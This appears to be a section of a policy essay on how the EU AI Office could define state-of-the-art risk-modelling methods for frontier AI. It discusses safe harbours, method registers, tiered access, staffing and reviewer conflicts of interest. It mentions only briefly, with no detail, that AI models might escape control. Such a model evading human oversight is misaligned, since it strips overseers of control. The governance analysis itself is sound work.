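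Jackson and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which protect people from legal consequences when they disclose a risk in good faith before anyone has a safeguard for it. This would help with embarrassing findings, but it would not reduce the cost of meeting a higher standard later. The AI Office could reduce that cost by promising not to judge past assessments by a new method and giving every company the same period to adopt it. The company that invented the method would then have an advantage over its competitors, because it would already be using it. A safe harbour would also need a time limit, or a company could report a serious risk and then do nothing about it.

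Jackson and colleagues report a broader worry that companies do not want to share data directly with a regulator. Workshop participants pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up to address similar reluctance in aviation. An AI equivalent could collect evidence about failed assumptions without requiring each company to report its mistakes to the regulator that can fine it.

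Critics could also object that a register would stop practice from improving, because companies would use whatever was on it and not look for anything better. The long revision cycle for best available techniques shows how this might happen. The AI Office could reduce the danger by listing several methods, accepting equivalents and giving every entry an expiry date. It could also record the assumptions behind each entry and review the entry when one of them no longer held. Suppose the register included the pathway calculation on the assumption that gangs need a week to adapt their software to each hospital. If AI models cut this to an hour, the entry would be due for review even if it had not expired.

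Publication could also help attackers, which is one reason companies redact their reports. Jan and Charbel list this danger among the arguments against their own campaign for more public risk models. Workshop participants favoured tiered access, in which the general structure of a risk model could be public while trusted technical bodies received the detailed scenarios and figures. Eder and colleagues apply the same principle in their register.

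This compromise works better for some risks than for others. Most of the steps in a ransomware attack are already public, so a diagram of them reveals little. For a biological weapon, the structure of the risk model may itself be the dangerous information. The AI Office might have to keep nearly everything about such a model confidential, and only a small group of reviewers could then verify it.

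The AI Office may also lack qualified staff to run any of this. If it received 20 methods a year and two experts spent three weeks on each, the reviews would take 120 weeks of work, or fewer than three full-time people, so the volume alone need not be a problem. It would be harder to find people who understand both risk modelling and the subject, and who did not help to develop one of the methods. Relying on outsiders would only partly solve this. The workshop's participants considered risk modelling and AI evaluation under-resourced, and Jan and Charbel found fewer than ten papers that modelled catastrophic risks from the most capable AI. Of the proposals here, requiring minimum content would take the least expertise from officials, because they could send back an incomplete risk model without judging its method.

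### Outsiders who want to raise the bar

Some advocates openly intend to increase companies' duties by publishing better methods. Jan and Charbel tell researchers that if they improve the state of the art, "in theory, the CoP [Code of Practice] requires companies to use your paper". They want the scientific community to agree on the best methods, for instance through workshops and expert surveys, so that the AI Office can force companies to apply them.

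They overstate the legal effect. The forefront can include several methods, so a better paper does not automatically oblige a company to abandon its current method. But the strategy could work if the AI Office followed expert opinion. A company might then reasonably object that people who answer to no electorate and bear none of the costs can change its legal duties.

One reply is that the law has always allowed outsiders' work to affect a company's legal position. Under the EU's product liability rules, a scientist's discovery can deprive a producer of a defence, whatever the scientist's motives. Measure 3.3 also serves the public, who bear the risk, so providers should not be the only ones who decide how carefully to assess it. Providers can also publish their own methods and criticise others'.

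The objection is stronger when it concerns who does the validating. In a field this small, the people who review a paper may share its author's aims. Two of the memo's co-authors, Henry Papadatos and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, have each helped to develop one of the leading methods, so they would benefit from the memo's proposal to let experts decide. This does not make the proposal wrong, but it does suggest that independent reproduction should count for more than a favourable review or vote, and that companies should be able to see and contest the evidence before the AI Office acts on it.

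### Questions that any definition must answer

Each proposal settles some of the following questions and leaves others to somebody's discretion.

- Forefront of what? The Code refers to research, governance and technology, and these can point to different methods. The simulation may lead in research, while the pathway calculation leads in governance because an official can follow it. A definition also has to say whether the best method is the one that estimates total harm most accurately or the one that leads to the best choice of safeguards.

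- Judged by whom? The workshop's participants saw some appeal in a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together the results of independent models. They also warned that governments have pushed that panel towards cautious estimates of climate change. AI developers would have similar reasons to prefer low estimates of risk, so the judges would need protection from companies as well as from governments.

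- On what evidence? For cyber-attacks, a definition could require a comparison with past incidents and a successful rerun by another team. If it required the same for loss of control, no method would pass. If it required only documentation for every risk, companies could ignore data that exist.

- From what date? The duty to use a new method could begin when its developers publish it, when another team reproduces it, or when the AI Office announces its decision. These dates might be a year apart. The announcement is the easiest for a company to notice, and a grace period of three months, like the one Brundage suggested for updates to the Code, would let it finish an assessment already under way.

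- At what cost? A company needs to know whether it can refuse to spend €2.7 million to find another 5% of attack routes, and whether the answer changes if it has 60 employees. Besides price and the provider's size, Mougan and colleagues would count how far an evaluation interferes with the provider's business, which can matter more to a large company than the price.

- For which risk? A single method is unlikely to be the best for ransomware, epidemics, manipulation and AI models that escape control. The AI Office could answer separately for each and start with cyber-attacks, where it has the most data. A company would then have a definite standard for one of its four mandatory risks, and for the other three it would still have to justify its own choice.
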